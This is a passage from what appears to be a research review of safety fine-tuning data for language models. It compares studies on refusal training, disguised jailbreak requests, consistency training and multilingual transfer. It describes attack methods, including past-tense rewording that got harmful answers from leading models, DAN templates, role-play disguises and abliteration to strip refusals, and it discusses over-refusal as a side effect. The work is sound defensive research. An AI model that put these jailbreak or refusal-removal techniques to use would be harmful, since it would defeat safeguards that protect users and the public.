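Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues began with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter chat versions of Qwen 2.5, all of which already refused many harmful requests. To build a collection called Egida, they took 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets and disguised them in about 20 styles, which gave 61,830 prompts. Each model's DPO data contained only the training prompts it had answered unsafely, between 2,153 and 6,410 of them, and the tests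 used unseen categories and styles.

One set of experiments varied the number of harm categories in the training data (1, 2, 4 or 6), and another varied the number of attack styles (1, 2, 4, 8 or 12). Both were repeated at several dataset sizes. More variety lowered the attack success rate in some comparisons, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. The researchers conclude that variety "helps with robustness but is not fundamental".

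Training on all the data lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model. For three of the four models, most of that improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, while the smaller Qwen model kept improving roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Model family also mattered a great deal. After only 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

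Larger datasets also made some models refuse more benign requests that resemble harmful ones. The larger Llama model became the safest of the four, but with close to 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of these benign requests. The smaller Llama model didn't have this problem until the researchers added data from other sources. With 50,000 examples, it refused up to 35% of the benign requests in a large collection and 70% in a harder subset. The larger Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 examples. The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases such as apologies, so these rates are approximate.

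The experiment may not have cleanly separated volume from variety. There were only 2,949 requests in total, some of them in the test set, so a training set of 6,410 examples must contain more than two versions of each request on average. If the data has only one attack style, every example has to be a different request, whereas with 12 styles the same request can appear several times. At a fixed size, adding styles may therefore have meant using fewer requests, and restricting the data to one category may have meant using more styles for each request. If both kinds of variety help, trading one for the other would leave the attack success rate about the same, which is what the researchers saw.

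### Why the two studies disagree

A plausible first explanation is that the models differed in what they had learned before the experiments. Wu and colleagues' model still had to learn that requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm all call for care. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models had already learned this, so they had less to learn from examples in another category. Attack success rates in their tests varied little between categories, which fits this explanation.

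The same explanation works badly for attack styles, because training on more of them brought no significant improvement in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' tests. If a model knows what is harmful but fails to recognise it in disguise, training on more kinds of disguise should help. The variance formula for crossed factors also implies that a dataset with few styles should do worst when success rates vary widely between styles, as they did in these tests.

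The training styles may have had little in common with the test styles, which would reconcile these results. The most effective attacks differed from model to model, even within one family, so a dozen examples may not be able to teach a general skill of recognizing disguised harmful requests. Another possibility is that DPO mainly made the models more likely to refuse. A generally more cautious model resists attacks in every style, and its caution depends more on the amount of training than on the content of the examples. The larger Llama model fits this explanation, since its safety and over-refusal rose together, but the larger Qwen model became safer without refusing more harmless prompts.

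The training method could matter too. In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model learns how to respond to a user as well as when to refuse. Before training, Wu and colleagues' model often gave irrelevant answers or repeated the question, and they noticed that training on refusals made it more helpful. Varied requests might simply be better at teaching a model to respond sensibly. With DPO on a chat model, by contrast, every example corrected an existing failure.

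That last feature also evens out the difficulty of the data. Every training prompt in Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' experiments had succeeded against the model, whether the set contained one style or twelve. In their experiment on style, Wu and colleagues filtered only the mixed set for success. The large advantage of mixed styles therefore appeared where the mixture was also harder, and it largely disappeared where difficulty was similar. This difference in difficulty is the simplest explanation for the disagreement about styles. It does not apply to the results on wording or categories, because Wu and colleagues did not filter those sets for success.

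Nobody has yet run the experiment that would decide between these explanations. It would involve training the pretrained and chat versions of one model with each method, on both single-style and mixed datasets that had passed the same filter. That makes eight combinations, each needing several runs.

### Leaving out harm categories

If safety training in one harm category carries over to others, developers can leave some categories out of the training data. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this carryover in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, keeping the number of examples fixed. After they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only to be helpful, it gave harmful answers to 92% of 240 harmful requests. They then trained it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples came from many categories, from harassment alone,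 or from illegal acts alone.

The researchers repeated each condition with answers based on four different statements of values. The table gives the average harm rate across the four, calculated from their results.

| Harmful answers (%) | Before safety training | Broad examples | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 requests | 92.1 | 8.6 | 24.8 | 13.1 |
| Chemical and biological | 97.6 | 10.1 | 39.3 | 9.0 |
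| Cybercrime | 89.2 | 12.4 | 32.5 | 15.4 |
| Misinformation | 90.7 | 9.1 | 26.7 | 20.5 |
| Harassment | 85.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Illegal activities | 93.2 | 6.7 | 16.4 | 9.7 |

The researchers searched the harassment examples for chemical and biological content, and the illegal-acts examples for misinformation, to make sure that one test category was new to each narrow model. They found two overlapping prompts among 700 in the first search and none among 700 in the second, and trained only on prompts without overlap. Training on harassment examples alone achieved two-thirds of the reduction in harmful chemical and biological answers that training on broad examples achieved. Training on illegal-acts examples alone achieved 86% of the reduction in misinformation that training on broad examples achieved.

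Most of the benefit transferred, but important gaps remained. The model trained only on harassment still gave harmful answers to chemical and biological requests about four times as often as the broadly trained one. The model trained only on illegal acts gave harmful answers to misinformation requests more than twice as often as the broadly trained one. Breadth across categories clearly helped this model when the number of examples was fixed.

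Concentrating the examples in one category brought no visible benefit, even within that category. The broadly trained model did slightly better on illegal activities than the model trained only on that category, and slightly better on harassment than the model trained only on harassment, although the harassment test had only 21 requests. In Wu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the narrow model did somewhat better on the two categories it was trained on.

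The choice of category also made a large difference. Training on illegal acts left an overall harm rate of 13%, compared with 25% for training on harassment. A likely reason is that "illegal acts" covers many kinds of situation, as non-violent crime does in TRIDENT, while harassment covers fewer. The number of categories in a dataset is therefore a poor measure of its breadth.

The content of the answers mattered just as much. After training on harassment alone, with the same prompts in both cases, the harm rate for misinformation was 9% when the answers followed a statement based on virtue ethics and 52% when they followed one that told the model to defer to human authority. All of these figures are harm rates on direct requests, so they do not show how category breadth affects resistance to disguised ones. A model that had become reluctant to answer requests of any kind would also score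 well on them.

Other work has found transfer to unseen categories under different conditions. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) trained LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, on safety data with the privacy examples removed. The model still behaved safely in categories it had not seen. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tests a classifier that flags unsafe prompts. When trained without examples on certain risk topics, it recognised requests on those topics about as well as a fully trained version in three cases out of four.

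Transfer also occurs in tools that clean training data. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a reference model trained on harmful examples to choose which tokens in a customer's data a model should learn from. The researchers excluded privacy harms from the reference model's training, then included them in the customer's data. The model that learned from only the selected tokens remained much safer than one that learned from all of them. Both this method and the classifier only have to recognise harm, which may be easier than learning to respond well to it.

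These results may have a common cause. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that models use one internal mechanism to produce many types of harmful answer. If so, training that weakens this mechanism with examples of one harm should also make the others less likely. Disguised requests pose a different problem, because the model may not detect that they are harmful.

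LLaVA's behaviour fits that distinction, because it handled a new subject better than a new form of input. Training it on the text-only safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues made it safer on text, but *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* concludes that text alone is not enough for a model that also reads images.

### Leaving out disguised requests

The most informative experiment on the form of requests is an older one, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched logs of real chatbot conversations for ways users had tried to get around safety training. They found 105,438 instances and grouped them into 5,688 distinct tactics. They then had language models disguise requests with two to seven tactics at a time. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 examples of four types: direct harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and benign look-alikes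 of each.

"WildTeaming at Scale" trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general instructions, with refusals removed, together with different parts of WildJailbreak. The full mixture used 50,000 of each type of WildJailbreak example.

| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered (%) | Disguised harmful requests answered (%) | DAN attacks that succeeded (%) | Disguised harmless requests refused (%) |
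|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct, harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 2.0 |
| Direct, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 44.3 | 54.8 |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Direct and disguised, harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

Training on direct requests did little to prevent harmful answers to disguised ones. The harmful and harmless direct examples together almost eliminated harmful answers to direct requests, but the model still answered 57.5% of the disguised ones. Training only on disguised requests, harmful and harmless, transferred much better, reducing harmful answers to direct requests from 59.1% to 20.8%. The disguised examples were versions of the direct ones, so a difference in harm categories is unlikely to explain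 this asymmetry. A disguised request still contains the harmful request, so a model that learns to find it there has learned part of what it needs to handle the direct version.

The last three columns show that when the disguised training examples were all harmful, the model refused more than half of disguised harmless requests, apparently because it had learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak. Adding disguised harmless examples nearly eliminated these refusals and also reduced the success rate of DAN attacks, which came from another source, from 44.3% to 16.0%. Wu and colleagues and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues could not have found these effects with harmful requests alone.

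The harmless examples probably removed a shortcut. If every disguised request in the data is harmful, a model can learn to refuse based on the disguise alone, which works on attacks from the same generator but fails on attacks that look different. Once some disguised requests are harmless, the disguise no longer predicts the right answer, and the model has to respond to the underlying request. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the effect on over-refusal, but the improvement against DAN is just as striking.

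Part of the improvement may come from the extra data, since adding a type of example usually makes the training set larger. If each type contributed 50,000 examples, as in the full mixture, the table allows a fairer comparison between two sets of equal size. DAN attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time against the model trained on direct and disguised harmful requests, and 16.0% of the time against the model trained on disguised harmful and harmless requests. At equal size, examples that contrasted harmful with harmless requests helped more than additional harmful ones.

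Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they replaced part of their unsafe prompts with safe data, attack success rates rose, and they advise against mixing the two. But their safe data came from a general preference dataset, not from look-alikes, so a model could learn nothing from it about the boundary between a harmful request and a similar harmless one. They also based their advice on attack success rates, which would not show any benefit to users with harmless requests. Their result is a reason to choose harmless examples carefully, but it does not weaken the case for look-alikes.

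The model trained on all four types of data answered 1.7% of new disguised requests from WildJailbreak, but DAN attacks succeeded 14.0% of the time. The WildJailbreak requests came from the same process that generated the training data, so that held-out test may understate how vulnerable the model is to other attacks. Even DAN attacks may not be entirely new in kind, because Jiang and colleagues took the tactics in WildJailbreak from real conversations, where users also paste templates like DAN.

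Jiang and colleagues' model kept improving with more safety data after most of Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' models had levelled off. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones made a significant difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to respond satisfactorily to more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests combined. The model, Llama 2, had no previous safety training in this experiment, and it had to learn when to help as well as when to refuse. The levelling off at 2,000 examples in Egida probably reflects the models' earlier alignment rather than a general limit on how much safety data is useful.

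Direct and disguised are broad groups, so a developer also needs to know whether training on one disguise helps against another. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this for a detector by leaving particular attack methods out of the training data. A detector trained on attacks from one automated search method recognised attacks from another, and one trained on requests that a language model had repeatedly rewritten recognised attacks based on persuasion. The detector needed examples of a similar type of attack, though not of the exact attack. The same may be true of refusal training, since Wu and colleagues also attribute success on unfamiliar attacks to similarities with the training styles.

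If families of attack matter more than individual styles, counting styles exaggerates the variety in Egida. Of the 11 named styles in its training set, three add different instructions to the request, two add different distractions, and two are versions of ReNeLLM, so the 11 styles belong to about seven families. The test set is even more concentrated, since seven of its nine styles are variants of one method, FuzzLLM. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues average attack success over styles, so FuzzLLM can dominate the result. Their experiment shows that adding styles from this list did little against these test attacks. Adding whole families and testing on several others could give a different result.

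## Training on rewordings of the same request

Once a developer has the forged-reference request and a safe answer to it, they can easily add reworded versions of three kinds. A near-duplicate paraphrase asks for the same letter in other words. A systematic change of form rewrites many requests in the same way, such as turning each into a question about the past. A consistency pair matches a disguised request with the plain one and trains the model to answer the disguised request as it already answers the plain one. All three add depth to a dataset, but there is good evidence only for changes of form and consistency pairs.

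### Near-duplicate paraphrase

Researchers could measure what paraphrases add by taking one set of harmful requests, training separate models on one, two, four or eight paraphrases of each, and testing the models on new requests. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to do this for refusals.

The nearest equivalent is *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), which fine-tuned a Llama model on facts about companies, using one to five phrasings of each fact. Accuracy rose with the number of phrasings and began to level off at about three. Refusals may benefit less, because a model has to learn new facts from the training data, whereas a chat model already knows that forgery is wrong and usually recognises a reworded request for it. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested leading models on direct harmful requests across many languages, paraphrased templates did better than the original template in some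 cases and worse in others.

Two other results do not settle the matter. Wu and colleagues found their seven-point advantage for richer vocabulary by varying the wording across requests, not by wording each request several ways. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) found that training two open models on a quarter to a half of the available attack prompts made them about as safe as training on the full set. That experiment cut the total number of prompts, so the redundancy could be in the requests, the wordings or the attack styles.

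In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used sets of paraphrases to train guard models, which classify answers as safe or unsafe. Some guards were sensitive to wording. One gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos generated paraphrases of each answer, computed one target score for the set, and trained the guard to give every paraphrase that score. For the larger of two Llama Guard models, the average rate at which a paraphrase reversed the verdict fell from 45% to 25%. Accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, although the training used no human labels.

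When Pinneri and Louizos used the plain average of the paraphrases' scores as the training target, verdicts changed even less often, but accuracy fell because training pushed the scores upwards. A guard can be consistent and still be wrong, for example by calling everything safe. The improvement in accuracy came from a target that allowed for outliers and usually leaned towards caution.

Consistency across ordinary paraphrases also carried over only partly to new styles such as legalese and pirate talk. Among answers that the larger Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe, the share with a reversed verdict fell from 58% to 37%. Among answers it had confidently rated safe, that share rose from 6% to 10%, and the same share rose from 19% to 27% for the larger Granite Guardian model. Pinneri and Louizos say the gains generalize to unseen styles, which seems to overstate the results.

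### A change of tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) exposed a large gap in the safety training of chat models with a much simpler change of style. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted an attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. A single past-tense question worked 57% of the time, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The 20-attempt rate was lower, at 65% and 73%, when two other judges scored the answers.

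Results on other models varied widely. Over 20 attempts, the past tense succeeded on 53% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Neither model had given a harmful answer to any direct request. Questions about the future worked less well, succeeding on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% of requests to Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety datasets may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. The attack was also weaker on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that make them recognizable in any tense.

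The researchers then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. They took 50 of the 100 requests, made 394 past-tense versions of them (about eight each), and paired every version with the same one-sentence refusal. They used the other 50 requests for testing. Every training set contained the same 394 refusals, but the number of ordinary conversations varied from roughly 900 to 19,300. The researchers measured over-refusal on 100 benign requests about similar topics.

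| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success, 20 attempts (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

None of the test requests appeared in training, so what the model learned about past-tense questions applied beyond the 50 training requests. This fits the formula for crossed factors, which implies that a model needs some past-tense examples but not one for every situation. GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused nearly all of the direct requests and only had to extend that behaviour to the past tense.

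Cutting attack success from 74% to 24% raised over-refusal by only three percentage points, but eliminating successful attacks made the model refuse more than a fifth of the benign requests. Adding more ordinary conversations to the training data made the model more helpful but weakened the protection. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve this trade-off.

They do not report how often the fine-tuned models refused harmless questions about the past, such as a historian's question about how wartime forgers copied banknotes. Every past-tense version they added called for a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse the past tense itself, much as Jiang and colleagues' model did with disguises. The obvious remedy would be to add harmless past-tense questions with helpful answers to the training data.

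The 74% baseline is also not quite comparable with the rows below it, because it seems to come from all 100 requests rather than the 50 test requests. One of the other judges gave the original model a success rate of 47%, which is impossible with 50 requests because each counts for two percentage points. The mismatch matters little, since the drop from 74% to zero is so large.

The experiment also doesn't show whether eight versions of each request were better than one, because the number never changed. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did vary it in *Rapid Response*, where they trained a classifier to block harmful prompts before they reach a model. They started with one successful example of each of several attack strategies and had a language model write up to 1,000 more in the same style. When they used fewer variants, they repeated the examples to keep the dataset the same size. Attacks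 succeeded 12% of the time on average when the classifier was trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained on the full set of variants.

That is a large benefit over exact repetition at a fixed number of examples. However, Peng and colleagues asked for each variant to have a different harmful goal from the original, so the variants added new requests as well as new wordings. Their result supports training on many requests that use a known attack style, but it does not show that many wordings of one request would help as much.

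### The past tense on later models

Models from late 2025 still had this weakness. Said and Sani (2025) wrote 60 harmful prompts set in Nigeria for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, on subjects such as local fraud schemes and tampering with electricity meters, and put each into several tenses. Changing the English prompts from present to past tense raised the rate of harmful answers from 38% to 83% for GPT-5.1, from 73% to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 60% to 85% for Claude Opus 4.5.

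The present-tense rates are surprisingly high for direct requests to leading models, possibly because of the prompts or the judge. The difference between tenses is therefore better evidence than the absolute rates, but some of it may reflect models correctly treating the two questions differently. For example, one prompt is about how to cheat in a supervised exam, and its past-tense version is about how students cheated five years ago, which a journalist or an examiner might reasonably want to know.

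Averaged over all the prompts in these tests, the rate of harmful answers fell from 60% in the present tense to 43% in the future tense. In the 2024 study, future-tense requests had been more successful than direct ones at getting harmful answers. But that study gave the future-tense versions 20 attempts each, while Said and Sani collected one answer per prompt.

*A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that image generators are also vulnerable to past-tense requests, and suggests this is because safety datasets consist mostly of present-tense instructions. The fine-tuning results on GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this explanation, since a few hundred past-tense examples were enough to remove the weakness.

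### Consistency training

Adding past-tense refusals fixes one form. Consistency training aims at a more general lesson, that a disguise should not change the answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to jailbreaks as follows:

1. Take a plain harmful request, called the clean prompt, and write several altered versions of it, for example by adding role play or placing it in a long list of harmless requests.
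2. Record the model's own answers to the clean prompt and to each altered version.
3. Keep the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt but answered the altered one.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its refusal of the clean prompt in response to the altered prompt.

The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the model supplies the safe answers, so nobody has to write them. The filter in the third step is essential because, without it, a model that answered the clean request harmfully would learn to be consistently unsafe. The filter left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on how readily each model refused. Each request had several altered versions, so there were fewer distinct situations than pairs.

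Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared consistency training with three alternatives. One used refusals written by an older model. Another was DPO, with the answer to the clean prompt as the better answer and the answer to the altered prompt as the worse. The third, activation matching, trained the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to resemble those on the clean prompt, over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. These are the results for Gemini:

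| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded (%) | WildGuardTest attacks that succeeded (%) | XSTest harmless prompts answered (%) | Disguised harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Consistency training | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Activation matching | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

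Consistency training almost eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests that the researchers disguised with familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. But the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the disguised harmless prompts. The two harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 prompts, so rates measured on them could be off by eight or nine points, though the drop in answers to disguised harmless prompts is much larger.

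The filter probably explains the loss in helpfulness. It keeps only pairs in which the right answer is a refusal, so a model can also fit the data by refusing any request that looks disguised. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests that resemble the disguised ones to reduce over-refusal, but they did not test this. They also found settings that made Gemini's safety gains smaller but reduced its helpfulness less.

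Their experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, did not have this problem. The clean prompts were multiple-choice questions with many different answers, so no single response could fit all the pairs. Consistency training raised the rate at which Gemini resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 86.0% to 89.2%, while its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly from 90.3% to 89.1%.

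### Fresh and stale answers

Irpan and colleagues expected the model's own answers to have two advantages over a fixed dataset: they would follow the developer's current rules and match the model's own level of ability. The first advantage follows from how the method works, but the evidence for the second is mixed.

In the sycophancy experiments, training Gemini on stale answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, sharply reduced its MMLU accuracy, to 66.4%. In the jailbreak experiments, the stale refusals came from the previous generation of the same model family, and neither they nor consistency training gave clearly better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less safe but more helpful after training on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash than after consistency training. The largest Gemma 3 model was safer but less helpful with stale refusals. 6.1% of ClearHarm attacks succeeded against it, compared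 with 11.0% after consistency training, but it answered only 69.9% of disguised harmless prompts, compared with 89.4%. MMLU accuracy was lower with stale refusals for all three models tested, by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

This form of consistency training uses the clean prompt only to get the answer. The model then trains on disguised requests paired with refusals, as it would in ordinary safety training. Since another model's refusals gave most of the same protection, most of the safety gains seem to come from the disguised prompts themselves.

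### Which lessons carry over

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on fixed answers leads a model to memorise the surface of its training data. In their version, the model being trained writes a new answer to the altered prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model then scores that answer, given the clean prompt instead. For each token, or piece of a word, training lowers the difference

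log p(token | altered prompt, trained model) − log p(token | clean prompt, frozen copy)

The difference is large when the trained model gives a high probability to a token that the frozen copy would rarely generate in response to the plain request.

Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and disguised versions of them, then tested the models on 100 other requests. Before training, prepared attacks succeeded between 32% and 38% of the time. After training, they succeeded at most 1% of the time with the new method and at most 4% with fixed answers. As with the past tense, training on a modest number of situations was enough to protect the models in new ones.

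The methods differed more when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on about 12% and 4% of requests to two Qwen models trained on fixed answers, and on no more than 1% when the models were trained with the new method. The two methods made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B about equally safe, but training on fixed answers reduced its accuracy on three general benchmarks to below 10%. The size of the new method's safety advantage is uncertain because Han and colleagues report inconsistent figures for fixed answers. They give an average attack success rate of 5% in their results but imply 13% in their abstract.

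Training on a very narrow set of situations can also transfer. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that list innocuous biographical facts about a person, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity and views. They trained a Gemma 3 model on 200 pairs, all using facts about Hitler, along with 200 ordinary examples. The model then stopped adopting the identities of 43 other figures as well. Many versions of a single case taught it a general rule, apparently because the right response was always to answer as itself.

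Gautam and colleagues had less success with jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues had cut the success rate of ClearHarm attacks on the largest Gemma 3 model from 76% to 11%. When Gautam and colleagues trained the same model on jailbreak pairs, the rate rose from 49% to 51%. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the model's own, which may explain the difference. The same training did more than halve the effect of users' mistaken suggestions on the model's answers.

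Consistency pairs can also teach behavior that is harmful in other situations. Some models produce distressed-sounding answers after a user repeatedly rejects their work. Gautam and colleagues paired calm answers with conversations of this kind in which the rejections were neutrally worded. Training on these pairs almost eliminated the distress, but the rate of successful jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is a suitable response to a user who dislikes a draft but not to one pressing for something dangerous.

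## Languages, translation and local entities

Only some models refuse to forge a reference as readily in Swahili as in English, although translation is a kind of rewording and a model that has learned why it should not forge one should refuse in both languages. Developers who want to close the gap can translate their existing harmful requests or write new ones involving local people, groups and institutions. Training experiments support adding languages for some models, but the evidence for using local entities comes mostly from tests of existing models.

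### English alone against twelve languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, measured how far refusals learned in English carry over to other languages. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers six languages they class as high-resource, meaning that plenty of training text exists in them (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese), and six they class as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian). A model wrote harmful questions directly in each language, using the same 14 harm categories and ten styles. Each question has a refusal as the better answer and a compliant reply as the worse one, the format DPO needs.

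Ordinary chat models already refuse in several languages, which would make the effect of new training hard to see. The researchers therefore started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models whose refusals other developers had removed by *abliteration*. This technique finds the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then removes that direction from the model's computation. Before retraining, the two models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test questions.

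The table shows attack success after DPO on four training sets, averaged over the high-resource and low-resource test languages.

| Training set | Question–answer pairs | 8B, high-resource (%) | 8B, low-resource (%) | 70B, high-resource (%) | 70B, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
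| All except English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All twelve (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Training on English alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. In the 70B model, however, attack success rates were still 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%.

The result was the opposite for the 8B model in low-resource languages, where balanced training was the worst of the four options. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced data gave the lowest attack success for both models, but in their table the 8B model's average rate across all twelve languages was 3.52% after balanced training and 2.52% after English-only training. In two outside tests of this model's toxic output, English-only training did better than balanced training on one (0.99% against 2.23%) and the two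 were level on the other.

The balanced set is also twelve times as large as the English one. Every run made three passes over its data, so the balanced runs had about twelve times as many training updates. For the 70B model, the set of six high-resource languages helps separate the effect of size from that of language. Adding five high-resource languages to English made the data six times larger and lowered attack success in the low-resource languages from 9.06% to 5.18%. Adding the six low-resource languages then only doubled the data, but the rate fell to 0.77%. Extra data usually brings diminishing returns, so this suggests that the languages themselves mattered.

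The language of the answers may partly explain the 8B result. After English-only training, the 8B model replied to Slovak questions in Slovak only 23% of the time, compared with 63% after balanced training. It gave harmful answers to 3.6% of Slovak questions after English-only training and 9.2% after balanced training. A model that switches to English may also fall back on the refusals it learned in English. This does not explain the Polish results. The two versions replied in Polish about equally often (76% and 80%), but the English-only version still gave fewer harmful answers (2.0% against 5.8%). The 70B model nearly always replied in the language of the question.

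RefusEU contains no harmless requests, and the researchers did not measure over-refusal. They had another model grade replies to 50 ordinary writing tasks in each language for correctness, from 1 to 5. In the low-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14 after English-only training. Its low attack success after English-only training therefore came with worse replies to ordinary requests in those languages.

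### One language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model separately on each of the twelve languages, with dataset size fixed at 2,889 pairs, and tested each version in all twelve. Averaging their results over the test languages gives an attack success rate of 2.5% after training on English, 3.5% after French, 15.1% after Lithuanian and 20.8% after Latvian.

In seven of the eleven other languages, including Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian, the model trained in English gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained in the language being tested. In Latvian, for example, attack success was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

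Latvian may have been a less effective training language than English or French because the model understands it much less well, and so learns less from each example. Weaker data could also contribute. When a researcher reviewed 100 pairs per language, the supposedly harmful answer was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones, and DPO has less of a contrast to learn from if the worse answer is harmless. But the count was also 63 for French, which was the second-best training language.

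Krasnodębska and colleagues also conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, but only some of their results fit. For example, attacks on the Spanish-trained model succeeded only 1.9% of the time in Portuguese. In Slovak, however, the rate was 6.1% after training on Czech, its closest relative in the dataset, compared with 1.9% after training on French.

For this model, choosing a good language helped more than using several. A developer with 2,889 examples would have done best to write them all in English, at least among the single-language options that the researchers tried.

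### Transfer depends on the model

The 70B results show that English isn't always enough, and other model families differ just as much. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful English requests with safe answers, either alone or together with translations of the same examples. They updated less than 1% of each model's parameters, chosen because they belong to "safety pathways", which are linked neurons that contribute to refusals.

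On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, English-only training lowered the attack success rate for Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding translations lowered it to 2.3%. For Qwen3 (8 billion parameters), the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% with translations. The paper appears to have swapped Qwen3's rates before fine-tuning on MultiJail and a second test, AdvBench-x, but both rates (15.2% and 22.8%) are below 23.4%, so English-only training evidently did not make Qwen3 safer on MultiJail. It probably did on AdvBench-x, where adding translations lowered the rate further, from 5.9% to 1.8%.

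Translations contain no new situations, so this experiment comes closer than RefusEU to isolating the effect of language. But it doesn't hold the amount of data fixed, because the translations were added to the English examples.

Miao and colleagues also left one language at a time out of the training data. Attack success on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average across five omitted languages. It fell from 10.2% to 1.9% for Korean, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% for Bengali. They ran this test on Gemma, the model that had already gained a great deal from English alone, so the result may not hold for Qwen.

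A likely reason for transfer between languages is that refusals in different languages share some internal pathways. Disabling the pathways that English shares with other languages raised the average attack success rate against Qwen on AdvBench-x from 33% to 92%, while disabling the same number of random pathways left it unchanged.

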